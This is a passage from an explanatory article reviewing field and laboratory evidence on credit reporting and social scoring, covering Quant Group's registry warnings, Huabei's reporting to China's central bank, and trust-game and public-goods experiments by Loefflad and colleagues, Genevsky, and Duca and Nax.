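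In the second experiment, Quant Group chose 2,631 people who had not yet accepted loans it had approved, and warned 1,189 of them. Among those who went on to borrow, the warning cut the default rate by 3.7 percentage points, from 11.6% in the unwarned group. Warned people were also more likely to accept the loan, by 4.1 percentage points after adjustment, although the unadjusted gap was only two points and could have been due to chance.

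The warning made no measurable difference to people who had borrowed from Quant Group before. Liao and colleagues suggest that these borrowers already knew about the registry. They also defaulted much less than new borrowers to begin with, in under 4% of cases, so there was less room for improvement. New borrowers had the reporting rule in their contracts too, but some acted on it only after seeing a one-sentence warning on their phones.

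The message was a nudge in form, since it didn't change anyone's options or costs. But it probably worked by telling people about consequences that were much more than a nudge. A default stays on the registry for five years even after the borrower has paid it off, and can block a mortgage or a credit card. A record of repaying on time can help a borrower get either one. The warning therefore described both a penalty and a reward, and the experiments cannot show how much each contributed to the fall in defaults. The rise in acceptances suggests that the reward mattered to some people, because a threat alone should have put borrowers off. The rise came from people without credit cards, who had the most to gain from building a record with the banks.

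Quant Group also phoned 221 of the people it had warned in the second experiment, and 43 completed an interview. About a quarter of them said the warning had affected their repayment, and about a fifth said it had affected their decision to borrow. The measured effects were only about four percentage points each. These 43 people may not be typical, but the comparison suggests that the share of people who say a system influenced them can be several times the share who would have acted differently without it.

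### When Huabei began to report

Ant, the company behind Sesame Credit, also offers Huabei, which lets shoppers delay a payment or split it into instalments. In September 2021 Ant announced it would start passing Huabei users' records to the central bank's registry. In *The Use and Disuse of FinTech Credit*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) followed 137,042 users from four months before the announcement to eight months after it.

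People used Huabei less. The share of users who paid with it in a given month fell by four percentage points immediately and settled about 14 points lower. Huabei's share of their spending through the payment app Alipay averaged 47% over the whole period and fell by about seven points. The policy applied to all Huabei users, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, so this evidence is weaker than that from a randomised experiment. But Ant had not cut users' credit limits, and bank card payments through the same app rose, so a shortage of credit or a general fall in spending is an unlikely explanation.

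Dong and colleagues also compared the 5% of users who had defaulted before with everyone else. The past defaulters cut back more, and their rate of being over three days late fell by 5.8 percentage points more than other users' rate did. Some of that may reflect less borrowing, since users with no bill to pay can't be late. Across all users, the researchers found no significant change in defaults, which were already rare. Most people had been repaying all along, and they changed how much they used the service.

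In a survey of 1,506 Alipay users, more than 500 worried that Huabei could damage their credit record even if they never missed a payment. The researchers matched the answers to payment records and found that users who worried more had cut their use of Huabei more. This is evidence in favour of surveys, since people's stated fears matched their behaviour, at least among the 15% or so who responded. Discounts were the top reason respondents gave for using Huabei, and the chance of raising their Sesame score ranked seventh.

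The records also show selection. Dong and colleagues compared 12,000 people who first used Huabei in the year before reporting began with 12,000 who started afterwards. The later group was about two years older on average and 7.5 percentage points less likely to have a default on record. Reporting may have made some of them more careful, but it probably also deterred the people most likely to default. Comparing only the default rates would make this look like better behaviour, even if no individual had changed.

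Both studies test credit reporting, not scores for civic conduct. A bank uses someone's past debts to judge a future one, whereas a city that awards points for giving blood or picking up litter has to attach a reward from some other part of life, so the results do not easily carry over. They do weaken the claim that rewards outweigh penalties, because they show that many people change what they do when a bad record has real consequences and they know about them. That claim came from a survey in which few people faced a penalty.

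### One round of the trust game

Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags (2024) tested scores for something closer to general trustworthiness in *Social Scoring Systems for Behavioral Regulation*. They used the trust game in a laboratory, in which one player can give money to another who is free to keep it.

Suppose Anna and Ben each start with 10 units. Anna sends Ben all of hers, and the experimenters double the amount, so Ben now has 30 and Anna has nothing. If Ben returns 15, both finish with 15 and are better off than before. If he returns nothing, he leaves with 30. Anna may foresee this and send nothing, in which case each keeps 10. The amount Anna sends measures her trust. The share Ben returns of the 20 units he received measures his trustworthiness, and a share of 0.75 leaves them with equal amounts.

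In the versions with a score, Ben starts with 1,000 points and a standing of A, on a scale that runs down to E. He loses 38 points if he returns nothing. He loses four points for each unit he falls short of a third of the money, two for each unit between a third and a half, and one for each unit between a half and the equal split. Whoever meets Ben next can look up his standing before deciding how much to send.

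The experiment took place in Munich in 2022, and the analysis covers 148 people, mostly students. They played in groups of four, with new pairs each round. After each round, a die roll gave a 95% chance of another, so nobody could plan to cheat in the last round. Some groups had a transparent score, where players saw their own points and knew the range of points for each standing. Others had an opaque score and saw only the standing. The remaining groups had no score, just reminders to treat others fairly. All the players knew that an institution was monitoring them, so the comparison isolates the effect of adding a score to monitoring.

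On average, second movers returned 67% of what they received under the transparent score, 59% under the opaque one and 52% with reminders alone. If Anna had sent everything, she would have got back about 13, 12 and 10 units respectively. First movers sent an average of 7.9 units under the transparent score and 6.4 in both other conditions. The opaque score made people more trustworthy but didn't make others trust them more. There were only 39 groups, and members of a group influence one another, so these gaps are less certain than they would be if the same number of participants had acted independently.

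The transparent score was also harsher on players whose scores had fallen. Among players who looked up their partner, those in the transparent condition sent about 6.7 units less to someone with a C than to someone with an A, compared with 3.5 units less in the opaque condition. This is partly how the score works, since the prospect of getting less gives Ben a reason to return money. But Loefflad and colleagues describe no way to earn back points deducted for poor behaviour, and a player who is sent nothing has no chance to behave well.

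### Scores that conduct could not change

A second set of experiments found that scores made people slightly less cooperative. *Social credit scores reduce interpersonal cooperation and trust* (Genevsky, 2025) began with the public goods game, which tests cooperation in a group. Four players each have 50 cents and choose how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter triples the pot and divides it equally among them. If everyone gives everything, each ends up with $1.50. If one player keeps her 50 cents while the others give theirs, she ends up with about $1.63 and they get about $1.13. The group earns the most when everyone gives everything, but each player earns more by keeping her own money.

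Genevsky recruited the 1,116 participants online and first asked them about their education, finances, moral behaviour and social status. He then randomly gave each of them a score of A, B or C, but let them believe that it reflected their answers. Nothing they did in the game could change their score.

Contributions fell when participants could see the scores. Genevsky reports an average drop of 1.83 but gives no unit. If the unit is cents, the drop was less than 4% of the 50 cents participants could give. It cannot be dollars, because nobody had that much. In his main comparison, the rounds without scores always came first, so participants might have become less generous over time regardless of the scores. But he found the same pattern when he compared separate groups on their first set of rounds, which makes that explanation less likely.

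The scores had a bigger effect on whom people cooperated with. Genevsky counted an A as 3, a B as 2 and a C as 1, so the scores of a player's three partners could total from 3 to 9. Contributions fell by 2.92, apparently for each one-point drop in that total. If so, players would contribute about 17.5 less with three C partners than with three A partners, nearly ten times the average drop. Participants with an A responded most to their partners' scores.

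Genevsky's second experiment was a trust game with 773 students, who played for credits that could spare them a tedious task. Showing the scores reduced the amount they sent by 0.17 credits out of ten, or less than 2% of the stake. Each student played only one round as sender without scores, and always played it first, so this is weak evidence that scores reduce trust. More worryingly, receivers returned about 0.38 credits more for each step up in the sender's grade, so a sender with a C could get less back than a sender with an A who had sent the same amount.

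In the third experiment, 557 students saw what other players had supposedly contributed in an earlier game, along with their scores, and rated them on seven-point scales. At the same level of contribution, players with lower scores got worse ratings, and generosity improved their ratings by less. Genevsky concludes that the bias resists contradictory evidence, which is a little strong given his own estimates. Giving $10 instead of nothing raised even a low scorer's desirability as a partner by about two points, while having a C instead of an A lowered it by between half a point and nearly one. The students judged players mainly by what they had contributed, and to a lesser extent by their scores.

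### Why the laboratory results differ

In the Munich experiment by Loefflad and colleagues, a player's score depended on how they treated others. This gave players a reason to behave well and gave their partners useful information. Genevsky's scores gave participants no such reason, because those with an A kept it however they behaved. The scores also didn't predict how a partner would play, although participants thought they did. Genevsky was therefore testing the effect of a label, while Loefflad and colleagues were testing a label combined with an incentive.

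Another trust-game experiment supports this explanation. In *The influence of trust score on cooperative behavior* (2019), seeing a partner's trust score improved cooperation as much as seeing the partner's ID. In an article from Rotterdam School of Management, where he works, Genevsky instead distinguishes formal, centralised scores, which he objects to, from informal trust, which he accepts can grow through repeated dealings. But cooperation rose with the Munich score, which was also formal and centralised, so those features alone cannot explain his results.

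But linking a score to conduct does not always sustain cooperation. In Duca and Nax's *Groups and scores* (2018), 192 people played a game much like the public goods game in groups of four. In one version, players could see whether each of their current partners had cooperated in the previous round. Cooperation started slightly higher than without scores but then declined at about the same speed. The researchers think this is because a player in a group cannot punish one selfish member without hurting the others. In a pair, Anna can refuse to trust Ben without hurting anyone else. The choice of game may therefore explain part of the contrast between Munich and Genevsky's first experiment, but not all of it, since his second experiment used pairs and still found no benefit.

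The difference between groups and pairs matters for civic scores because much of what Chinese cities reward, such as volunteering and not smoking in public places, benefits a whole neighbourhood. But city officials can reward or penalise one resident at a time, which the players in these groups could not do. A civic score might therefore work more like the Munich one if it reflects what people do. In Longshan the score often did not, so the sanitation workers' situation there was closer to that of Genevsky's participants.

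Neither laboratory could reproduce life under a Chinese system. Most participants were European students or online workers playing for small sums, and other players, rather than a state or an employer, decided the consequences of a low score. No one risked losing a promotion or the right to buy a train ticket, had to live with a score for years, or could ask a well-connected friend to improve it. The experiments also made scores available to people as they made decisions. When Munich players could look up a partner's standing, they did so 60 to 70% of the time, whereas few passers-by in central Rongcheng knew of their own scores.
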